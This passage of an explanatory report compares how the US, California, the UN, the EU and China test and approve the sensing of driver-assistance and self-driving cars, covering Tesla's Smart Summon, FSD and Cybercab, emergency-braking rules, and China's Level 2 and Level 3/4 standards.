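Actually Smart Summon is a Tesla feature that lets owners call their car across a car park with a phone. It counts as Level 2 because the person with the phone is supposed to watch the car and stop it if necessary. When NHTSA opened its inquiry, it planned to check the car's top speed, whether the feature worked on public roads, and whether delays in the phone connection lengthened the stopping distance.

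NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), which closed the case on 3 April 2026, covers about 2.6 million cars. The agency counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, out of millions of uses. Nobody was hurt. The cars mostly hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards, typically early in a session. Users often couldn't see all the way around the car in the app.

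In two of the crashes, snow had partly or fully covered the front cameras. The software didn't detect the blockage, and the cars hit parked vehicles. The app was showing the obstructed view, but neither user stopped the car.

Tesla released six updates. The first two came on 15 January 2025, nine days after the inquiry opened, and improved detection of blocked cameras. Two more that month reduced the number of blockages the software missed because of snow or condensation. The fifth, on 6 February, improved how the cars perceive and react to moving gates, after a car drove into a gate arm at a garage exit. The last, in November, added object detections from a separate neural network.

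Releasing the feature and correcting it later worked well here. Drivers got a convenience they wanted, the damage was minor, and every affected car received the fixes. This was possible because the cars were moving slowly. A car has 169 times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 5 mph, so a blocked camera that causes a dented bumper in a parking lot could cause deaths on a freeway.

NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and mild, but added that it had not ruled out a safety defect. The closing document doesn't include crash rates from before and after the updates, so it is hard to tell how well they worked. Tesla could probably have found one of the faults before release by putting snow on a camera.

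### What the crash reports leave out

Releasing a feature first and fixing it later depends on someone noticing when it goes wrong. On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, about gaps in the data the agency collects. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they complained that the Standing General Order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive.

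The number of crashes is of little use without mileage. Suppose one company's cars have 40 reported crashes in 400 million miles and another's have 10 in 20 million. The second company has five times the crash rate, but someone who compared only the totals would investigate the first.

The crash data also omit near misses, traffic violations and incidents where cars block emergency services. This may be the bigger gap when deciding whether to release a feature, because these events are much more common than crashes and can reveal poor sensing before anyone is hurt.

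Companies can fill the gap with statistics of their own. Senator Markey's office lists several problems with Tesla's, drawing partly on a Reuters investigation:

- Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. Suppose FSD steers into a closed lane, the driver takes over, and the car hits a barrier eight seconds later. NHTSA's 30-second window includes this crash, but Tesla's statistics don't.
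- Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags went off with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. If only half of towed vehicles had deployed their airbags (an invented figure), a Tesla exactly as safe as the average car would appear twice as safe.
- The comparison includes all cars on US roads, which are much older on average than Teslas and have fewer modern safety features.
- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so its automatic reporting may miss some of the worst crashes.

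All four would tend to make FSD look safer than it is. Tesla's figures therefore don't establish whether FSD is more or less dangerous than a human driver.

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system that was never meant for comparing companies. That is a fair defence, and the reports can start an investigation, as they did with Avride. But mileage data would also make the early warnings more useful, because 10 crashes in a month could result from a new fault or from twice as much driving.

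Outsiders often can't learn what happened in an individual crash either. The senators write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its reported crashes, which it claims are confidential business information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports on crashes found in partly redacted federal records. A system can be on without causing the crash. But if a company redacts the description, nobody outside the company and NHTSA can tell whether the car missed a stationary truck or another driver ran a red light. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether such confidentiality claims are valid, though it is hard to see how the weather or the kind of object a car hit could be a trade secret.

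### A braking standard that tests sensing

Federal rules generally don't set requirements for sensing. The main exception is FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024. It will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. These systems brake when a crash is imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* requires the system to work at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. In tests, the car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). NHTSA's 2023 proposal set this limit at 62 mph when the driver also brakes and 50 mph when the driver does nothing. With half a second's delay and firm braking, a car at 50 mph needs about 47 metres to stop, so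 a test with a stationary vehicle also checks whether the car can recognise one at that distance.

At 72 and 75 mph, the speeds of the two Ford crashes, the standard would have required the cars to brake but not to avoid a collision. Braking might still have saved lives, because neither car slowed.

The pedestrian tests take place in daylight and in darkness, and some of the dummies cross the road. The night tests are run without street lights, using both low and high beams, according to Driving Vision News. Testing without street lights is much harder for a camera, and it is relevant because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

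The standard also tests for false braking, so a carmaker can't pass by making its system brake at everything. One object it defines for this test is a steel trench plate, which eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, describes as a plate that road crews lay over damaged pavement. Radar can wrongly register such a plate as an obstacle.

But the car only has to perform in the environmental conditions of the track tests, so it could meet the standard and still fail in weather that the tests exclude. The standard is also limited to emergency braking and does not cover features like FSD, which have to recognise hazards early enough to avoid an emergency.

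### The proposed delay

Carmakers must comply with the automatic emergency braking standard by 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers have an extra year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years. The public can still comment on the proposal, and the 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts a new one, although the headline of the agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision. A carmakers' lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025.

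NHTSA says it extended the compliance deadline for automatic emergency braking because cars from the 2025 model year struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light, a reason that supporters of waiting would recognise. Morrison wants the systems to be "thoroughly tested, reliable, and trusted". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, and confounding when the government is speeding up the release of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

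About 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking, and the delay would let carmakers spend two more years selling systems that fail to detect pedestrians at night. NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year. The delay could therefore result in more than 700 additional deaths, minus those prevented by cars that meet the standard early.

The best argument for the delay is that carmakers rushing to pass the track tests might accept more false braking on real roads than those tests would reveal. NHTSA is asking for data on this. If false braking is rare in systems that can already pass, the argument for waiting is weak. NHTSA also wants to add a procedure to check that the system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver, which would be a useful step towards testing degradation detection.

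### The tests that the Model Y passed

NHTSA also rates new cars through its New Car Assessment Program, which informs buyers but can't block a sale. In May 2026 the government announced that Tesla's Model Y was the first car to pass the programme's updated driver-assistance tests. According to The Next Web's *NHTSA says the Tesla Model Y is the first car to pass* (2026), it passed eight:

| Tests already in the programme | New tests |
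|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | Automatic braking for pedestrians |
| Braking before an imminent crash | Lane-keeping assistance |
| Extra braking force when the driver brakes too lightly | Blind spot warning |
| Lane departure warning | Blind spot intervention |

The government had given carmakers an extra year, until the 2027 model year, and Tesla was the only one to submit a car early. Being first is therefore little evidence of how Tesla compares with its rivals.

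The tests are relevant to sensing, because a car can't brake for a dummy it hasn't detected. But they assess basic safety features while a human is driving, not FSD, which has to choose its own speed and path for hours, through junctions and roadworks. NHTSA's investigation of FSD concerns glare, fog and dust, so the Model Y could pass every test and FSD could still have the defect the agency alleges.

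### The Cybercab's missing controls

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, robotaxis that have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles and states that Tesla had certified the cars as meeting all applicable federal standards. The agency wants to know what data Tesla relied on and how far the certification depends on a judgement that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

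Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reported that Zoox had applied for an exemption instead, and that its approval in July was the first for a commercial driverless car. NHTSA generally has to conclude that an exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle would be at least as safe as one that meets the standards. The exemption also limits how many vehicles the company can deploy and for how long. A company that certifies its own car avoids both the review and the limits. Techdirt, a technology blog, quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, as saying the inquiry probably shows that the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla".

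Tesla may have a reasonable case for omitting the steering wheel. Morrison said in July that federal standards don't require one, though they refer to it indirectly, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Omitting the brake pedal looks harder to defend. In June NHTSA proposed removing the requirement for a brake control that a person operates by hand or foot, which suggests that the agency reads the existing standard as requiring one.

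If NHTSA concludes that Tesla wrongly certified the Cybercab, it could force the car off the road for lacking a pedal. NHTSA has no comparable rule if the same car can't detect pedestrians in glare, so it would have to show a defect.

### California's permits

States can demand more before a driverless car goes into service. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers for driverless rides also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

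California's DMV has long required companies seeking a deployment permit to state the operating conditions they designed the car for, and to list common conditions, such as fog or wet roads, in which it can't drive itself reliably. The company must also certify that the car can't drive itself outside its operating conditions, and that it has tested the car and is satisfied that it is safe. This resembles the weak form of the claim, but California lets the company judge how good the sensing must be, and the DMV sets no maximum rate of missed detections.

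The state's power to restrict or suspend a permit is probably more important. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The DMV can act faster than NHTSA because it doesn't have to prove a defect in a whole fleet first, and it did so with Waymo's freeway driving.

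California is also starting to collect some of the information that federal crash reports omit. Since July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has allowed police to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has to report the notice to the DMV. Before a car hits someone, these reports could reveal that it repeatedly fails to recognise closed lanes.

These permits cover only cars that drive themselves. California doesn't treat a Level 2 feature as autonomous, so Tesla can sell FSD to drivers there without a permit. The strictest checks therefore apply to a few thousand robotaxis but not to the millions of cars that depend on an attentive driver for safety.

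### Bills in Congress and planned federal rules

As of mid-2026, Congress was considering three main bills on the subject, which Covington summarises:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles, and allow cars without manual controls |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 | Reform the new-car ratings, require a review of federal standards every four years, and give NHTSA one year to decide on exemptions |
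| BUILD America 250 Act | Set federal safety requirements for automated trucks and buses, including incident reports, and allow a federal agency to override some state rules |

As Covington describes them, none of the bills would require a sensing test or a safety case before release. The SELF DRIVE Act seems the most likely to lead to such a requirement, since NHTSA would have to write regulations and could include either one. A House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act in May with support from both parties. By overriding state rules, that bill could weaken state oversight of trucks, which would be a loss if the federal requirements turned out to be less strict.

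NHTSA is also planning its own rules. In June it withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme for automated vehicles that the Biden administration had proposed. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary programme wasn't enough. On the day the Cybercab entered service, the US Department of Transportation promised, in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the first federal safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles.

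In the July interview with Bloomberg, which Claims Journal republished, Morrison said NHTSA would first ask for comments on which driving skills to test, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The tests have to be objective enough for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its car passes. Such tests suit self-certification, but a company could tune its software to a fixed set of scenarios. NHTSA could reduce that risk by varying the speeds, objects and light within published limits, so that a car has to handle the whole range.

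The planned standards are for automated vehicles, so they might not apply to FSD while a human supervises it. In March the NTSB recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for Level 2 systems too. NHTSA had not responded by midyear.

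## Approval before sale: UN rules, Europe and China

In Europe and China, a carmaker needs an authority's permission before it can sell even a Level 2 feature. It therefore has to produce evidence before release, whereas NHTSA usually collects it after crashes have happened. How well this protects people depends on what evidence the authority requires.

Many of Europe's technical rules come from a United Nations body in Geneva, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Countries that apply one of its regulations under a 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals.

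### Regulation 157 sets a minimum range

Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways. The original version took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. The car's sensors must have a forward range of 46 to 150 metres, rising with its top speed, and must cover the full width of the neighbouring lanes.

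The regulation also requires the car to recognise when poor visibility shortens its sensors' range and to respond, for instance by slowing down, refusing to switch on or handing control back to the driver. The manufacturer explains how the car does this, and a testing body assesses the explanation.

Another rule limits how long the car can take to notice a vehicle cutting in. It has to avoid a slower vehicle if, as that vehicle enters the lane, the time to collision is more than

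v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

In the formula, v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds for the car to react and then assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared. For a vehicle travelling 50 km/h slower, the limit is 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 metres. The rule applies only if the vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A tracker that takes 1.5 seconds to detect that a car is moving over would fail, even with long-range sensors.

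Fixed figures like these suit a narrow task such as motorway driving. A motorway has no junctions and hardly any pedestrians, so a regulator can list most of what the car has to detect, which is much harder to do for city streets.

### Regulation 171 relies on a declaration

Regulation 171 covers Level 2 features, which the UN calls driver control assistance systems. The forum adopted it in March 2024 and first revised it a year later. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has annexes on the system's detection capabilities, a declaration of what the system can do, and physical tests. The manufacturer describes what its system detects and its limits, and the authority audits that description and checks parts of it on a track.

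Having to declare what a feature can detect forces a company to find out how good its sensing is. But an accurate declaration can still describe poor sensing. Suppose a carmaker declares that its feature recognises a stationary car at 80 metres. At 130 km/h, with half a second's delay and firm braking, the car needs 111 metres to stop, so the driver has to brake before the feature detects the obstacle. Regulation 157 would not allow this, because at Level 3 the driver does not have to watch the road.

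### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 has much the same content but belongs to a 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States and China. A briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), explains that the global regulation takes effect through each country's own rulemaking. NHTSA would therefore have to write a US rule before it became binding there.

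Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) predicted that the new framework would enter into force within about a month. However, countries have six months from the July notification to object to Regulation 185, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main requirements: audited safety management, credible testing, continuous monitoring after release, and a data recorder in the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), testing must take place in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and the results go into a safety case.

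A safety case for sensing might claim that a taxi travelling at up to 50 km/h in rain will not hit a pedestrian who steps into its lane. The company would support this with the detection range it measured in artificial rain, the miss rate in recordings of real rain, and evidence that the car slows when its view gets worse. The examiner then looks for gaps, such as having only daytime recordings or only adult pedestrians.

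The forum chose this approach over fixed pass marks partly because the same regulation has to cover motorway lorries and slow city shuttles, and a single detection range would be too short for one or needlessly long for the other. A safety case also has to cover whatever the vehicle will meet in its operating conditions, not just a published list of tests. Regulators don't have to rewrite the rule each time the sensors change.

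The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how good a system must be to gain approval. The "competent human driver" standard has no numerical threshold, and a company can't compare its crash rate with that of human drivers until its cars have driven many millions of miles. Two examiners could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Outsiders can check a 150-metre range with a tape measure and a dummy, but they can't check a confidential safety case. Monitoring after release helps, but it finds faults only once the cars are in public use.

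Mutual recognition makes the examiner's skill especially important. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether an authority that accepts another country's approval also needs the competence the draft demands. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom's representative replied that the requirement applies only to the authority that grants the approval. A small country could therefore have to accept a driverless car whose safety case its own officials can't assess. Companies would also have a reason to apply in countries where examiners ask the easiest questions.

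The forum can still add firmer requirements. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that also follows the UN rules, reports that the forum's working party adopted non-binding guidance in September. In November, seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029. Experience with the first safety cases could show which parts of the sensing evidence are common enough to become numerical requirements.

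### The Dutch study of Tesla's FSD

The best-known recent test of European approval is a Level 2 feature, Tesla's FSD Supervised. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for use in the Netherlands. Tesla used Article 39, an EU procedure for technology that existing rules don't fully cover. It lets one country give provisional approval, which other countries can choose to recognise until the EU decides. Ford used the same route for BlueCruise.

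RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. RDW spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs. It also compared data from 1.8 million km that test cars had driven in Europe with FSD with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and RDW's experts reviewed the statistics.

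This is far more than any US authority required before customers got the feature. But 1,000 runs spread over the 65 cells of the test grid described earlier would come to only about 15 per cell. Even if the car passed all 15, we could only exclude a failure rate above about one in five in that cell, by the rule of three. RDW may have concentrated on the hardest cases, which would be sensible, but it hasn't published a breakdown.

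The 1.8 million km are too few to compare crash rates. At the US rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about two reported crashes and one injury over that distance. RDW must have relied on more frequent events, such as hard braking or interventions, or on its own tests. It says it can't always give details because some information is commercially sensitive. The comparison may also overstate FSD's safety if trained staff drove the test cars, since they would probably watch the road more closely than ordinary owners.

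RDW has slightly softened its public conclusion. When it announced the approval, it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver makes the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in its later explanation it wrote "at least as safe". Both times, RDW attributed the system's safety to the monitoring rather than the sensing. That is reasonable for Level 2, but it makes the approval weak evidence that the cameras reliably detect anything in particular.

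If FSD is about as safe as other Level 2 systems, the 18-month wait deprived Dutch Tesla owners of some convenience and probably led to very few extra deaths.

### What 24 million kilometres can show

According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km "without any relevant incidents" by some time after mid-June. The rule of three gives 95% confidence that such incidents happen less than once every 8 million km.

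That is encouraging if "relevant" includes every crash with an injury, because human drivers at the US rate would have about 11 reported injuries over that distance. But RDW doesn't define the term, and Dutch roads are safer than American ones. The record provides almost no evidence about deaths, since human drivers at the US rate would have only about 0.16 deaths over the same distance.

RDW's wording also leaves open whether FSD was on for all of those kilometres. If it was on for half of them, the limit becomes one incident per 4 million km.

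The incident record measures the driver and the system together. If a system dangerously misses something every 8,000 km and drivers catch all but one in 1,000 of those misses, there is one incident per 8 million km. A system that makes a dangerous miss only every 80,000 km would have the same record if its drivers failed to catch one in 100. RDW could tell these systems apart by counting how often drivers intervened and reviewing what the car had missed.

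The drivers were also new to the feature. The average car had covered only about 600 km, and in Mueller's study people gave the system less attention by the fourth week than in the first. The figures also come from a Dutch spring, when days are long and there is hardly any ice. RDW has temporarily increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, so it should be able to see whether the record worsens in winter or as drivers get used to the system.

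American data can't easily fill the gap because, according to RDW, the US and European versions use different software and are not comparable. Tesla therefore can't simply cite its US mileage as proof, and the European version may not have the defect NHTSA alleges. Fog and low sun are the same on both continents, however, so it would be useful to know how early the European version detects them.

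### Ice, moose and speeding

Officials in several countries had doubts about Tesla's automated-driving technology. Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology* describes emails, obtained by Reuters, in which Jukka Juhola of Finland's transport agency asked whether Tesla seriously meant to let drivers take their hands off the wheel at 80 km/h on ice.

A car needs to detect hazards from much farther away on ice. At 80 km/h, with half a second's delay, it needs about 46 metres to stop on a dry road. If ice cuts its deceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 176 metres. A system that reliably detects a pedestrian at 120 metres is more than adequate on the dry road, but on the ice the car would have to slow to about 65 km/h to stop in time. The car also has to recognise the ice, which can be hard to see. A driver whose hands are off the wheel may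 take longer to correct a skid.

Nordic regulators also asked how the system would handle moose. Moose are dark, often cross roads at dusk, and can come through the windscreen in a collision. Software has to predict that one standing at the roadside might walk out. Developers in California may have few recordings of this, and Dutch test drivers won't have encountered many moose, so a track test in Finland or Sweden would be the obvious way to find out how the system responds.

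Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency was "quite surprised" that FSD could exceed the speed limit, and thought it shouldn't be allowed to. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), a guide to the EU decision, includes a picture of FSD doing so. ETSC has long called for independent investigation of crashes involving automation, which would be valuable here because RDW both approved the system and judges which incidents are relevant.

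The objection to speeding is strong. Suppose a pedestrian steps out just far enough ahead that a car at 50 km/h, braking firmly after a half-second delay, can stop in time. The same car at 60 km/h would hit them at about 37 km/h. Tesla could reply that traffic often moves faster than the limit and that a slow car can cause problems too. That argument is partly persuasive on a motorway, but on a street with pedestrians, software that speeds uses up some of the safety margin that good sensing provides.

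The regulators' correspondence also included praise. A Danish official wrote that the cars "did perform very well in the complex traffic" of Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch one praised how FSD handled the roundabout at the Arc de Triomphe. Neither comment contradicts the worry about ice, since a system can drive very well in a crowded city in October and still be unready for a dark road in Lapland.

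Regulators also worried that drivers could bypass the safeguards against phone use and that the name would mislead people. Tesla has since renamed the feature Tesla Assisted Driving, removing the claim that the car drives itself.

### The vote in Brussels

An EU committee of national representatives has to decide whether the Dutch approval should apply across the bloc. It did not vote at two earlier meetings, and the next one has moved from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The committee may vote then. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population. Nearly a dozen countries have already followed the Dutch, the largest being Italy.

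The committee's approval would let Finns use the feature based on a mostly Dutch investigation. Performance on dry Dutch roads is reasonable evidence of performance on dry Danish roads, but not on icy ones. The committee would apply the weak form of the claim if it approved the feature for ordinary conditions and required the car to keep it off on icy roads until Tesla had passed winter tests. For this to work, the car would have to detect ice, or at least keep the feature off when the temperature makes ice likely.

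### The Xiaomi crash and its consequences

China tightened its rules after a fatal crash. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric saloon hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three students died. According to the timeline Xiaomi published, the car was travelling at 116 km/h at night with its navigation-assist feature, a Level 2 system, switched on. Roadworks had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic to the other side. The car detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later. The car hit the barrier at roughly 97 km/h, two to four seconds after the warning.

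At 116 km/h, a car with firm brakes needs about 106 metres to stop if the driver takes one second to react. In the first two seconds it covers at most 64 metres. So the driver reacted faster than most people would and may still have had no chance of stopping in time. The car did detect the obstacle, but too late for a supervisor to help.

At a meeting in April 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) told carmakers that they could no longer test and improve driver assistance through remote updates to customers' cars without approval, Reuters reported. They had to test the software properly first. The ministry also told them not to advertise such features as "autonomous" or "smart" driving.

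Requiring approval before sale is almost the opposite of Tesla's approach in the United States, where customers used beta versions of FSD for years. It prevents a company from using the public to find basic faults, but it could also delay good fixes, such as Tesla's early updates to Smart Summon. A sensible rule would let a company restrict a feature or correct a fault quickly, but require full testing before an update adds new abilities or lets a feature operate in new conditions.

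Enforcement has continued in China, where four agencies began a one-year campaign in August 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The campaign checks, among other things, whether companies have tested their driver assistance adequately and whether their marketing matches what the cars can do.

### What China's Level 2 standard tests

China's mandatory standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Li (2026) reports in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 had such systems, so the standard will reach most of the market. It was introduced because of uneven product quality, unclear limits and frequent crashes caused by misuse, according to 孙 (2026) in *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准发布*, a People's Daily Online article.

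MIIT's own statement, in 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), notes that the standard follows Regulation 171 but adds track scenarios with their own pass conditions. MIIT's *Intelligent and connected vehicle — Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system* (2025), the consultation draft of September 2025, sets them out in detail. The final version may have changed some of the figures. These are the main tests of sensing for navigation-assist systems, the most capable of the three types it covers:

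| Scenario | Set-up | Repeated at night? |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned car | Lies across the lane with its roof towards the test car | Yes |
| Cut-in | A car 50 km/h slower moves over in 3 seconds and ends up 1.5 seconds from a collision | Yes |
| Cut-out | The car ahead starts to leave the lane 3 seconds before it would hit a stationary car | Yes |
| Roadworks | Rows of cones close the road ahead | Yes |
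| Cardboard box | A brown box, 50 cm on each side, in the middle of the lane | Yes |
| Stationary road user in a bend | A car, scooter, cyclist or child in the lane | Yes |
| Car at a junction | Crosses from the left at 40 km/h as the test car goes straight on | Yes |
| Child at a junction | Walks across at 5 km/h as the test car turns left | No |

The last three apply to systems that work away from expressways. A car normally passes if it hits nothing and the feature stays on, so it can't pass by handing control back at the last moment. With the box, the car may also pass by slowing to a safe speed before hitting it, though the draft doesn't specify that speed.

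In most of these tests, the car approaches at the highest speed its driver can set, so the top speed a feature can offer depends on how well it senses. A company whose system can't stop for an overturned car at 120 km/h can cap the feature at 80 km/h and try again. It can't pass by having the car drive well below the set speed, because in a preliminary run the car has to reach at least 90% of the highest speed that can be set.

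The scenarios are well chosen. The roadworks layout, with cones across the road and a lane opened on the opposite side, closely resembles the Xiaomi crash. An overturned car looks little like the vehicles in most training data, so that scenario tests whether the software will brake for a solid object it can't easily label.

The cut-out test resembles both Ford crashes. For a test car with a top speed of 120 km/h, the car ahead drives at 100 km/h and the test car follows at the same speed. If the test car follows one second behind and can't see past the other car for the first 1.5 seconds of the manoeuvre, it has about 74 metres left when the stationary car comes into view. It needs 69 metres to stop if it starts braking half a second later. A system that waited another half second to confirm the obstacle would hit the stationary car.

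The Chinese draft's cut-in test is easier than Regulation 157's limit for the same difference in speed, although both are set at 1.5 seconds. The UN measures the time as the other car enters the lane, while the Chinese draft measures it once the car has finished moving over, when the test car has already had a second or more to notice it.

The biggest weakness is that the car does each test only once, so a car that fails a scenario 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing it. Requiring the car to pass every scenario partly makes up for this. Over 20 runs, a car that fails 5% of the time in each would pass them all only 36% of the time. But a car with a serious problem in a single scenario could easily pass by luck. The child crossing the road also appears only in daylight, which is a strange omission because darkness is a large part of the danger to pedestrians.

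Testers also drive the car on public roads for at least 72 hours, a third of it at night if the feature works then. The drives have to include tunnels, low sun ahead and the headlights of oncoming cars. By the rule of three, 72 hours without a failure shows only that failures happen less than once every 24 hours of driving on average.

### A test for recognising fog and rain

The same draft includes a direct test of degradation detection. The company states how much rain and fog its feature can handle, and the testers drive the car into worse conditions. The car is supposed to recognise this and tell the driver to take control immediately.

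| Company's claim for fog | Visibility in the test | Company's claim for rain | Rain in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not for use in fog | 350 m | Not for use in rain | 10 mm an hour |
| Down to 200 m | 150 m | Up to 15 mm an hour | 20 mm an hour |
| Down to 100 m | 75 m | Up to 30 mm an hour | 40 mm an hour |
| Down to 50 m | 25 m | Up to 50 mm an hour | 70 mm an hour |
| Below 50 m | No test | 50 mm an hour or more | No test |

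This is the second test that the weak form of the claim needs, and no US rule has a similar one. MIIT would also require companies to list the limits their system can't detect and explain why the system is safe despite them, much as NHTSA asked Tesla to do after its crashes.

The draft test has two serious flaws. The first is that the car only has to warn before it leaves the fog or rain, which must cover at least 200 metres of road. Driving 200 metres at 100 km/h takes about seven seconds. A car could warn after 150 metres and pass the test, although it would already have hit anything stopped 100 metres into the fog. The testers could fix this by putting a soft dummy car in the fog.

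The draft's second flaw is that a company can get an easier test by exaggerating what its feature can do. If it claims the feature works in the thickest fog, it skips the fog test, and the track tests for obstacles all take place in dry, clear air. The company must still submit its own evidence for the claim, and examiners could reject it. But a carmaker that tells customers its feature works in all conditions should face a harder test than one that claims less. If a company claims its feature works in fog, the testers should repeat the obstacle tests in fog.

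### Watching the driver and the next version

The draft requires closer driver monitoring than the Ford system provided. The first reminder must come within five seconds of the driver looking away. If the driver ignores every stage, the system must start bringing the car to a stop within 23 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car covers more than 700 metres in that time. After three escalated reminders in half an hour, the system must lock the driver out for at least 30 minutes. Drivers must also complete training before they can use the feature.

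Letting a reminder stop once the driver has looked at the road for 0.2 seconds would undo some of this, because nobody can take in a motorway in that time. Each of the San Antonio driver's last glances before the crash would have been long enough to stop a reminder.

A company also can't rely on an old approval if it changes the number or position of a car's cameras, radars or lidars. The same applies to new software that affects performance. Under such a rule, a carmaker that dropped radar, as Tesla did in 2021, would have to show the authority that its cars still sensed well enough without it.

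### Levels 3 and 4 in China

China published a second mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It covers Levels 3 and 4 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the mandatory standard followed several crashes, some fatal and some involving robotaxis.

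China's national rule uses a safety case, as the UN rules do, but adds conformity tests, according to IGARR's *China* (2026). China's representative had told the UN forum that the rule would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions. This combination is probably better than either method alone. The tests catch a car that can't do the basics, whatever the manufacturer claims in its paperwork, and the safety case covers conditions that no list of tests could include.

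The draft set the same general level of safety as the UN, at least that of a qualified and attentive human driver. Ian's *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* explains that, despite rumours, the draft did not require lidar. That was a good decision, because a rule that requires a certain sensor can keep out a better design, and the Ford crashes show that a car can have the right sensor and still not brake.

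### The regimes side by side

The entries for China's Level 2 standard use the 2025 draft.

| Regime | Who decides | Sensing evidence | Conditions tested | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3, motorways) | National approval authority | Minimum range for each top speed, plus an audit | Track tests, and an assessment of how the car handles poor visibility | Company reports critical incidents |
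| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) and the EU's Article 39 | One national authority, then an EU vote for new technology | Company's declaration, audit and tests | For FSD: tracks, cities and extreme weather, without published results | Yearly reports, monthly for FSD |
| UN Regulation 185 (Levels 3 to 5) | National approval authority | Safety case, with no general minimum range | Whatever the operating conditions include | Continuous monitoring and reporting |
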